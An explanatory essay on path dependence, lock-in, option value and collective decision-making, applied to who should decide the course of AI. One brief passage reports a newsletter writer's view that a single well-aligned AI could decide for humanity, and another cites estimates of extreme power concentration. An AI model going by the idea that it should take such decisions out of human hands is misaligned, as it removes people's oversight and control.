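# Early commitment to one technological path, and who should decide about transformative technology

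## What it means to commit to a technological path, and who decides

On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 millimetres) apart. This spacing, or gauge, comes from horse-drawn coal carts. George Stephenson, the British engineer who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830, had earlier worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle that used it, and he kept it for steam railways. The gauge spread because other builders copied his line and later railways had to connect with theirs. Most engineers since then have preferred a broader gauge, according to the economic historian Douglas Puffert. They would choose one today if they were starting afresh, but they do not think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

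Cases like this motivate two claims about powerful new technologies. The first is that an early commitment to one design or direction is hard to undo, so the decision should wait. The second is that no inventor, company or government should make such a commitment alone. People often make these claims together, lately about artificial intelligence (AI), but the claims rest on different arguments.

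### Paths and lock-in

A technological path is a line of development in which each design builds on the last, so that skills, equipment and money gather around it. The economist Giovanni Dosi described an early version of the idea in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He argued that technical progress comes from the interaction of technical and economic forces, and that neither buyers' demand nor scientific advance explains it alone.

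Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, took an exact definition from probability theory. A random process is ergodic if the odds of finding it in any given state eventually settle to the same figures, wherever it starts and whatever happens on the way. A path-dependent process is one that is not ergodic, so its history never stops affecting those odds.

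A made-up case shows the difference. Suppose an industry has not yet settled on design A or design B. Each year it has a 30 percent chance of settling on A for good, a 10 percent chance of settling on B for good, and a 60 percent chance of staying undecided. At the outset, the probability that A will eventually win is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If the industry settles on B in the first year, that probability falls to zero and stays there, although A's merits have not changed. The definition does not imply that this is a misfortune, since B may be just as good. David complains that critics treat path dependence as if it meant inefficiency.

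Industries often stay on a path because of increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology tends to become more attractive as it spreads. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else has good reason to join it, and a small reward will not persuade anyone to switch. A dog running into the road may have determined which side won. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, later gave the best-known model of such contests between technologies. Railways had a further reason to keep the same gauge. Puffert points out that none of the original gauge-specific equipment is still in use, but a railway almost never replaces all its track and wheels at once, and whatever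 it buys next has to fit what it kept.

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a path costs so much that users and makers stay on it even if another would have served better. Finland's railways are an example. Their rails lie 1,524 millimetres apart, a gauge inherited from the Russian empire at independence in 1917. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Commission called for a plan to move such networks to the European standard. The Finnish government then hired consultants, who concluded that converting the national network would cost too much for the benefits, Railway Gazette reported. Two years later the government began planning a smaller project, a European-gauge line from the Swedish border into northern Finland. The Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Spending limits session makes historic decision to launch Rail Nordica planning project* (2025) cited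 military mobility and security of supply, and put the cost of reaching the city of Oulu at more than €1.5 billion. European Union funds might cover up to half of the building cost, according to Kaleva's editorial *Kaikki pumppuihin pohjoisessa* (2026). In September 2026 the government granted €46 million towards the planning, and Saarela (2026), in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*, reported hopes of a line in the 2030s.

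So lock-in comes in degrees, and events can change the cost of switching. In David's usage, a locked-in system stays where it is until some outside force or shock changes the conditions. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who doubt that markets often get stuck on bad technologies, use the term much more narrowly, for cases in which everyone knows they would gain by switching even after paying every cost of the switch. David replies that rational people would already have left such a state, so this definition removes the problem by wording alone. He also thinks it considers the costs too late. Once a country has built the wrong network, keeping it may well be sensible, but some of the cost of living with it or replacing it could have been avoided.

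The worry about premature commitment is that people will make a choice that is hard to reverse before anyone has tried the alternatives enough to compare them. "Premature" describes what people knew when they chose, so the outcome doesn't show whether a choice was premature. People can also commit prematurely without being foolish. David reexamined several disputed cases, including the QWERTY keyboard and the rival video cassettes of the 1970s, and found that people had acted deliberately and mostly for profit. They didn't foresee what others would build on their work. For example, the engineers who finished the first successful QWERTY typewriter had no idea that touch-typing manuals would one day exist.

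### Which path, how fast, and whether at all

A government planning a railway first has to decide whether it wants one, then which gauge to use and how quickly to lay the track. People arguing about new technologies tend to treat these three decisions as one, which causes much confusion because an answer to one settles little about the others.

For AI, choosing a path includes decisions that look technical. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists model architecture, training data, and the rules of conduct that developers build in afterwards. He also includes whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, or keep the model behind a company's own service. He expects these choices to leave "foundational imprints", or lasting traces, in later systems. That is plausible, but he argues for it largely by analogy with railways and computers,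 and does not measure how much of one generation of models survives in the next.

The decision about pace is separate. Several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and one can support those calls while being content with the present kind of AI. Whether to go ahead at all is another decision, and it can come up more than once. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, people can refuse a technology when someone proposes to invent it, and again when someone proposes to use it. A refusal may also be narrow, as when someone objects to one design of nuclear reactor but not to nuclear power.

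Pace and path affect each other, but slowing down does not by itself keep a choice open. If every company halves its speed along the same path, the industry reaches the same place later. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to try another design, or to learn something about the current one that could change the decision. David treats this as an ordinary trade-off between the expected value of further information and what the present generation loses by waiting. Much depends on how fast the relevant knowledge is growing, because a long wait adds little when it grows slowly. It is also possible to move quickly without committing, by paying for several designs at once and dropping the worse ones, which takes more money instead of more time.

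### "Do not commit early" and "decide collectively"

A person can hold the first claim without much of the second, as David does. He thinks public policy should try to keep options open for longer than impatient market participants would like. But he thinks the best role for government may be to improve the information that private firms and public agencies use to make their own choices, and he does not conclude that the state or the public should choose the winner. A single company could even keep its options open with no public role at all, by continuing to develop rival designs in its own laboratories.

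The second claim can also stand without the first. Parliament responded to the "gauge war" between Britain's early railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. Few people in Britain could vote at the time, but the procedure was at least collective in form, and it was meant to close the question. The Great Western Railway nevertheless kept its own broad gauge until 1892. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* is a present-day example of the same combination. It argues that more people need a say before anyone makes consequential decisions about AI. The essay favours a worldwide process of in-person public deliberation, but it grants that there may be no time for one and endorses the call to "act now".

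The claims can even conflict. A public vote that ends in a binding standard is itself a commitment, and few people will want to reopen it after a long and expensive procedure. Keeping options open, meanwhile, usually requires an authority strong enough to hold firms back, because an economist's recommendation will not stop firms that are free to go ahead. This again raises the question of who controls that authority.

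### Who decides about AI in December 2026

In practice, a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make most of these decisions, together with their investors and the governments of the United States and China. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Daly, 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*). Universities once led the field but now have a small part in choosing its direction.

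Jedlička identifies a slightly different group of decision-makers. He writes that seven large American technology companies, from Alphabet to Nvidia, and a handful of others control leading AI research, with backing from banks, venture capital and government agencies. His list mixes laboratories with their suppliers and shareholders, and he does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does show that a developer cannot choose a path alone. Training a frontier model takes chips, data centres and a great deal of borrowed or invested money, and the people who supply these have a say in what gets built. He adds that in China the state itself directs vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

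The American government has so far left much of its share of the decision to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen, a critic, concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. The document could also suggest that the government has the final say, since the companies evidently wanted the President's signature.

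How far a government could overrule a developer is a matter of guesswork. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forum writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government figure in most of that risk. Routes led by a company head come to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The writer admits that the numbers are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning is still a useful check on the common view that companies answer to nobody.

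Everyone else mainly decides how AI is used. Schools, employers and public agencies choose where AI belongs in their own work, and the European Union has binding rules for AI on its market. Daly complains that people can have wide freedom to choose among the options on a screen but almost no influence over what those options are. Daly also notes that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI, though calling for them does not create them.

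### Four positions

One of the four main answers to this situation is to keep several paths open, and it mainly concerns when to choose. Its defenders cite increasing returns and the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. David's advice on public policy is an example of this answer.

A second position is that the people affected should decide, through representatives or through a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and recommend. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for using such assemblies for AI. Part of the argument is the unilateralist's curse, the bias towards action that arises when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone. Xiyue (2026), who is drawn to assemblies,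 asks in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* which questions about AI they suit.

Others would leave the choice to many independent developers. They argue that nobody has to pick a path for society, because rivals try different ones and the owner of a better design can profit by attracting users to it. Liebowitz and Margolis supply much of the economic reasoning for this view.

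The remaining position is that a few leading developers should decide, since they understand the technology best and a small group can be more cautious than many competing developers. Its opponents often state it more bluntly than its supporters do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

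These positions overlap. Someone may favour many developers because they keep more paths open, or may want a public assembly to order a delay. The positions also don't cover every possible answer, since all four keep the choice in human hands. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) ranks the answers to "who decides?" from narrowest to widest, and the narrowest is a single well-aligned AI, on the ground that it would decide better than people.

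Much of the disagreement is about facts. If early choices have seldom locked in an inferior technology, the case for waiting is weak and the case for independent developers is stronger. If individuals have seldom changed the course of a technology, it matters less which of them is in charge. AI may already be so far along one path that few alternatives remain, in which case the remaining decisions are about pace and use. The case for collective decisions depends on public procedures that handle technical questions at least tolerably well, and on some way to bind rival companies and states that would prefer to go ahead. If they can't be bound, a public decision to wait could leave the choice to whoever ignores it.

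## The case for not committing early

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the argument against early commitment its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can change a young technology fairly easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow".

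Collingridge had little faith in trying harder to predict the harm. He thought decision-makers should accept that they will make mistakes and prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find and fix, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling complain in their 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his proposals for dealing with it.

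He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of remedying it if it turns out to be wrong. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since abandoning it wastes less money. He also favoured choices that are insensitive to error, where people discover a mistake quickly and the wrong option costs little more than the right one. He wanted to keep several technical options available so that society never depends on just one.

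A country that builds many small power stations can change its plans after the first few, whereas one that builds a few giant stations has committed most of its money before the first one runs. The drawback of building small is the loss of economies of scale. Collingridge looked for four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

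He also described how a commitment can produce evidence in its own favour. Energy planners assume that demand will grow quickly and build extra capacity just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Planners can then learn little from the technology's success about whether they chose well, because they never saw what demand would have been if they had spent the money on efficiency instead.

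Genus and Stirling find gaps in Collingridge's argument. He wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them before the effects are known, or how they would prevail over more powerful interests. Some of his advice also seems too strong. Following the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, he favoured small steps, and he even argued that people should avoid any decision they cannot take incrementally. Taken literally, that would rule out a national railway gauge, which is useful only if nearly every line adopts it.

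Flexibility is valuable but requires giving up other benefits, and Collingridge's list of good qualities does not show how much to give up. Economists have tried to work this out with models, which also explain more precisely why correction becomes expensive.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a market can end up committed to one design without anyone deciding that it should. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose A or B on arrival and keep it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B.

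Both technologies also improve with use, so an adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same one. An R type who chooses A receives a + r × (number of earlier A adopters), where a is A's initial value to that person and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. Choosing B gives the same person b + r × (number of earlier B adopters), where b is smaller than a. S types have their own values of a, b and r, with b larger than a.

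Suppose that A is initially worth 10 to an R type and B is worth 6.5, that these values are reversed for an S type, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. An R type initially prefers A by 3.5 but chooses B once B is 4 adopters ahead, and an S type chooses A once A is 4 ahead.

While A's lead over B is between −3 and +3, everyone chooses according to taste. The lead therefore follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability depending on which type arrives next. Once the lead reaches +4, S types start choosing A as well, and every later arrival increases it. At −4 the same happens in favour of B. Mathematicians call these points absorbing barriers because the walk never comes back from them.

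Standard results for random walks give each technology a 50 percent chance of taking the market from an even start, with lock-in after 16 adopters on average (4 × 4). If A starts 2 adopters ahead, it is 2 steps from its own barrier and 6 steps from B's, so its chance of winning is 6/8, or 75 percent. Each extra adopter raises its technology's chance by 12.5 percentage points until the lead reaches a barrier, after which further adopters don't change the outcome.

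A market locks in faster when people's own preferences are weak compared with the advantage of joining the majority. If people gave up their favourite only when the rival led by 10 adopters, lock-in would take 100 adopters on average instead of 16.

A technology that most adopters prefer is more likely to win the market, but it can still lose. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the model to cases where more adopters prefer one technology than the other. If 55 percent of arrivals prefer A and the barriers stay at 4, A wins about 69 percent of the time. In the other 31 percent of cases, the whole market adopts B, even though most people liked it less at the start.

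Arthur uses a simpler case to show that the winner can be the worse technology. All adopters are alike, but the two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose A returns 10 + 0.1n and B returns 4 + 0.5n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and the gap grows with each adoption. But after 15 adoptions of its own, B would return 11.5, the same as A after 15, and it would be better from then on. After 100 adoptions of a single technology, the next person would get 54 from B but only 20 from A. Nobody adopts B first because its early adopters would get less than they would from A, and the gains would go to later adopters.

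With the same figures, control cost rises as more people adopt A. Before anyone has adopted A, B has to compete with a payoff of 10, and a sponsor would have to pay B's first 12 adopters a total of 39 to choose it over A. If the sponsor waits until 100 people have adopted A, B has to compete with a payoff of 20, and the sponsor would have to pay 32 adopters a total of 264. A small subsidy achieves nothing at that stage. One large enough to revive B would go on to drive A out, so a government that wants both to survive has to keep its support between those levels.

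This is a good argument for keeping B in use, but a poor argument against intervening. In the model, the market locks in because each person acts in turn and nobody intervenes. Someone who knew the payoffs at the start should have committed to B at once. Both technologies are worth keeping in use because people usually do not know which will improve faster, and they can find out only if somebody uses both for long enough.

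The model also has limits that weaken the case. The two technologies share the market when they become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does once builders have used the best dam sites. They may also share it under increasing returns if the improvements from use eventually run out. Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology, but an owner of B who expected large profits later might pay the 39 to get it started. Arthur offered QWERTY as an example of lock-in to an inferior design, but historians dispute it, and we can't tell from the model alone how common such cases are.

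### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. They found that someone who compares only average gains and losses will make too many irreversible choices, because this comparison ignores that waiting keeps both options open while going ahead closes one.

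Suppose a government is deciding whether to commit to a new technology that has a 0.7 probability of bringing a gain of 10 and a 0.3 probability of bringing a loss of 15. The expected value of committing now is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Because this is positive, a government that considers only this figure will commit.

Suppose the government can instead wait, giving up 1 to learn which outcome to expect. If the news is good, which has a probability of 0.7, it commits and gains 10. If the news is bad, it declines and gains nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Waiting has an advantage even if the government does not dislike risk, because the whole advantage comes from being able to act on the news.

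Waiting can also be the wrong choice. If the government learns nothing from the delay, it faces the same gamble later, with its expected payoff reduced by 1 to 1.5. Even perfect information is worth only the expected loss it avoids, here 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. If waiting would lose more than that, for example because a disease is killing people or a rival is about to take the market, the government should commit now.

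Most real investigations fall in between. A safety study that would detect a bad technology half the time, with no false alarms, would save 2.25 on average, enough to justify a cost of 1. The detection rate would have to be at least about 22 percent to justify that cost.

Corrigibility also changes the calculation. Suppose the government could commit now and, if things went badly, withdraw after losing 3 instead of 15. Committing would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3, or 6.1, which is slightly better than waiting. This makes Collingridge's preference for correctable technologies more exact. People have much less reason to delay starting down a path if they can leave it without losing much.

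### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector begins with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to do large and lasting harm, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors already using it cannot go back. For example, schools might find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that the models harm students.

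Society learns by watching. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. The main example starts with a 20 percent probability that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

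A simplified version of the rule for one sector shows what drives the result. Let N be the sector's current output with the new technology and O its output with the old one. Let g and h be the yearly growth rates of these outputs, and let ρ be the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit counts for each year that people have to wait for it. If a disaster would cause damage of d times N, with d at least 1, the sector should switch when

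N − O > p × [O/(ρ − h) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − g)]

Here p is the annual probability that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The brackets contain the sector's loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future harm from the new one in excess of its output.

A rise in g, the new technology's growth rate, makes the technology more attractive but can also justify slower adoption. One reason is that damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology becomes more dangerous sooner. The other is that faster growth gives lasting harm more weight. With a discount rate of 4 percent, each unit of lasting net harm counts about 71 times once all future years are included if growth is 2.6 percent, and 500 times if growth is 3.8 percent. The benefits of safe use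 grow in the same way, but a short delay sacrifices only the first few years of them, when they are smallest, while a disaster could spoil all the rest.

In the main example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 percent. But under the rule, the first users start using the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it soon produces so much more than the old technology. Adoption of the slower one overtakes it after about 22 years.

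Those decades are best read as an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent probability by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. They simply assumed that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. The 60-year figure also depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and as the gap closes, the best level of adoption in the model falls towards zero. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead of slowing it.

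The result about private firms depends less on particular numbers. A firm counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so it adopts too early. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors where AI could do the most harm to the public are not always those where it would hurt the adopter. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax that differs by sector could correct this if the government knew the likely damages well. If it knew them only roughly, it could keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free. In the model, this always improves on leaving firms alone.

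The model is about pace, however. It includes only one new technology, so slowing down in the model cannot lead to a better design. It supports delaying the use of a risky technology, but it supports research into alternatives only if they are likely to be safer or easier to abandon.

### When people learn only by using a technology

In that model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether many sectors use the new technology or none. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. He distinguishes learning in the laboratory, which doesn't require adoption, from learning by doing, where people discover harm only if they use the technology and are more likely to notice it the more they use it.

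The earlier numbers can show the difference. Suppose a technology now brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 15 in each if it is harmful, with a 30 percent chance of harm. Using it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and so do laboratory tests when they work. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the tests, the average results over both periods are as follows.

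| Situation | Adopt everywhere at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Users can stop; harm shows only in use | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Users can stop; laboratory tests reveal harm | 9.5 | 7 |
| Users cannot stop; harm shows only in use | 5 | 2.5 |
| Users cannot stop; laboratory tests reveal harm | 5 | 7 |

Waiting is the best policy only in the last row, where adoption is irreversible and people can learn without it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume essentially this situation. In the third row, the best policy is a partial rollout to about 78 percent of possible uses, worth 5.2, because people learn nearly as much from it as from a full rollout and less of the economy gets stuck.

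If users can stop, it can make sense to try even a technology that will probably do harm. With a 50 percent chance of harm, the first period brings an average loss of 2.5. But users then learn whether the technology is safe and continue only if it is, which is worth 5 on average in the second period. In this example, a trial is worthwhile until the chance of harm passes 57 percent, compared with 40 percent if users learned nothing.

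Which row describes AI depends on how it is used. Gans notes that testing before release works reasonably well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in the world. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short trial of an AI tutor, for instance, may show that students become less motivated, but not the new ways of learning they would develop later. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a test and have wider effects only once millions of people use it.

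The argument for early adoption holds only if people can survive the first period and correct course afterwards. In the example, users can lose at most 15 before they stop. If the first harm could be a catastrophe that leaves no second period, learning by doing would be reckless. Partial rollouts reduce the danger only when the damage also stays partial, and the damage from a single release of a dangerous pathogen would not.

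### Improving a harmful leader instead of its rival

In that first paper, Gans recommended public funding for a variety of AI designs in case the leading one proved harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) presents a later model that complicates this advice.

Two designs, A and B, compete over two periods. A fixed number of scientists divide themselves between the designs, and each successful round of research improves a design by one step. Either design may turn out to be harmful, which people can discover only by using it. The harm would outweigh the benefits of a design improved once, but not those of a design improved twice.

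Suppose each improvement to a design adds a benefit of 10, and a harmful design does 15 of harm. Design A has improved once, and people now know it is harmful. Even in the sectors it suits best, it is worth 10 − 15, or −5, so they should abandon it. Design B has not improved yet, and nobody knows whether it is safe. The obvious plan is to move the scientists to B.

But another success on A would make it worth 20 − 15, or 5, despite the harm. A first success on B would make B worth 10 minus its expected harm. If B has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, it would be worth 7, and most of the scientists should work on B. At 40 percent, it would be worth only 4, and most of them should stay with A. The two plans are equally good when the chance is one third. Gans calls staying with A "doubling down", because researchers insure against harm by making the leading design good enough to be worth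 using even if it is harmful.

In the same model, however, the market draws too many scientists to whichever design is ahead, even when neither does any harm. A scientist who joins the leading project gets a share of its expected rewards but may add little to its chance of success, and the lagging project loses more by the move than the leading one gains. Regulation may therefore still have to push effort towards the lagging design, though less often than a simple rule of diversification would suggest. If both designs have already improved once and only one is known to be harmful, most of the effort should go to the other.

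Gans then ranks four policies for dealing with a design known to be harmful. Liability after the fact does best, followed by a tax on use, a ban on use, and a ban on research, though some of these tie in particular cases. A research ban comes last because it leaves the existing harmful version in use. A ban on use stops that, but it also blocks a later version whose benefits would exceed its harm, which a tax equal to the harm would allow.

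Liability also deals better with the untested rival. Gans assumes that regulators can tax or ban a design only once they have evidence against it, so a tax on A alone drives users to B as though B were safe. Under liability, B's users know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful, so they take that risk into account before anyone has proved it. This is a serious challenge to those who want restrictions in advance, since liability lets firms use what they know and adjust as they learn more.

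However, this ranking depends on assumptions that favour it. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger if the harm is so large that even the improved version would do more damage than good, because there is then nothing to gain from doubling down. Liability also works only as far as firms can pay. Gans caps what they owe at the benefit from the technology, and liability still ranks ahead in his range of moderate harms, but a company could not cover the damage from a catastrophe far larger than its assets.

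Whether harm grows with capability also matters. In the example, A's harm stays at 15 while its benefit rises from 10 to 20. If the harm instead grew in proportion, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, it would rise to 30 and the improved version would be worse than the original. Pollution from an engine may well stay level as the engine improves, but the damage from a system that helps people carry out cyberattacks would probably grow as the system improves.

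In this model, both users and scientists can switch designs in the second period at no cost, which removes much of the lock-in that Arthur described. The history that Gans cites is mixed. Governments forced a switch away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and regulation encouraged research that improved the substitutes. But petrol cars stayed dominant for decades after people knew that they polluted more than electric ones. A fine large enough to cover the harm can make users want to leave a design, but they can leave quickly only if a good enough alternative already exists.

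## The case for deciding collectively

A single company or government could follow all of this advice without consulting anyone, so the case for deciding collectively rests on two other arguments. The first is that when several people can each act alone, they tend to go ahead with too many harmful projects. The second is that, as a matter of legitimacy, people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it.

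### How the most optimistic person decides for everyone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly to have something to hunt. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people had been in a position to introduce rabbits, but Australia had almost none in the wild until a single person misjudged the danger.

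*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, N people can each carry out a project that would affect everybody. The project's true value to society, V, is negative if the project is harmful. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

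Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. A harmful project looks worthwhile only to someone whose error is larger than −V, so each person holds back with probability F(−V). All N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that somebody goes ahead is therefore

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With five people, at least one would go ahead 58 percent of the time, and with twenty, 97 percent. The risk rises because a larger group has more chances to produce one bad overestimate, even if its members are no more reckless or selfish than the lone person.

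If the five people vote and act only when a majority approves, they go ahead about 3 percent of the time, because three of them have to make the same mistake.

Voting also blocks some good projects. If V is +0.2, a majority of five approves about 65 percent of the time, whereas somebody would act 99 percent of the time if anyone could. Voting is less likely to block projects with large gains, because most people recognise them. Majority voting loses at most about 0.09 on average on a good project, whatever its value, while free action can lose 0.58 on a harmful one. The better rule depends on which projects are common. Free action would do better overall if more than about eight projects worth +0.2 came along for every one worth −1.

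The curse is milder when people can undo a project, though those who want it and those who don't may still waste effort doing and undoing it. Secrets are a hard case because one disclosure is enough to end them. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

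### Three ways to correct the bias

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The people involved can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, for example, they could not ask the world whether to publish their discovery without revealing it.

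People can also correct their own estimates. A person's decision to act changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, so each person should ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has judged against it. Careful auction bidders reason the same way. They bid less than they think an item is worth because the winner is often whoever overestimated it most.

For example, suppose that projects of this kind are worth zero on average and that their true values vary as much as people's errors do. Someone whose estimate is +0.4 should halve it to +0.2, because a high estimate is partly luck. The lower figure still favours going ahead, but if one other person has independently judged the project harmful, its expected value falls to about −0.17. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, an estimate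 above 1. If the true value V is −1, requiring an estimate above 1 cuts the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead from about 50 percent to 9 percent. To apply such a standard, people would have to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable their judgement was.

The remaining remedy is for everyone to accept the decision of a procedure, even if they still think the decision is wrong. The procedure could be an existing law, a majority vote, or even a rule that the tallest person decides. The tallest person is no wiser than the others, but letting only one person decide removes the extra chances of error. American microbiologists set up their own procedure in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms). They resumed under guidelines agreed at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

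A simpler example shows how the remedies compare. A project is equally likely to produce a gain or a loss of 10, and five people each receive a private report that is right 75 percent of the time.

| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a favourable report goes ahead | 1.2 |
| Each person acts on a favourable report 43 percent of the time | 2.1 |
| One person decides for all five | 2.5 |
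| The five vote, or pool their reports | 4.0 |

In the second row, people correct for the curse without communicating, by ignoring some favourable reports at random. This is the best they can do if they all follow the same rule, but they would do better to let one of them, no matter which, decide for the group. The curse is therefore an argument against leaving a decision to several independent actors. It gives no reason to prefer five companies acting separately to a single company with no competitors, although a vote among the five would be better than either.

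Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because if each country decides for itself whether to allow a technology, the country most optimistic about it decides for the world.

### When anyone can say no

The same formula applies when each person has a veto. If five people must all agree to a project worth +1, it fails 58 percent of the time because at least one of them wrongly thinks it is harmful. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some of their vetoes reflect different estimates of the common good, though others presumably reflect national interests.

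Unanimity is usually a poor way to combine what the members of a committee know. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* examines an exception, in which members gain or lose personally by how they vote. Under majority rule, a member can leave an unpleasant vote to others, since one vote often makes no difference. Unanimity makes everyone equally responsible, which can encourage members to be honest about what they know.

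Requiring everyone's consent replaces a bias towards action with a bias towards inaction. Someone who mainly fears premature commitment may accept that, because people can reconsider a technology they blocked but may not be able to withdraw one they released. The bias towards inaction is much less attractive if people die because of the delay.

### Why majorities do better, and when they don't

The case for majority voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority's answer becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of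 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

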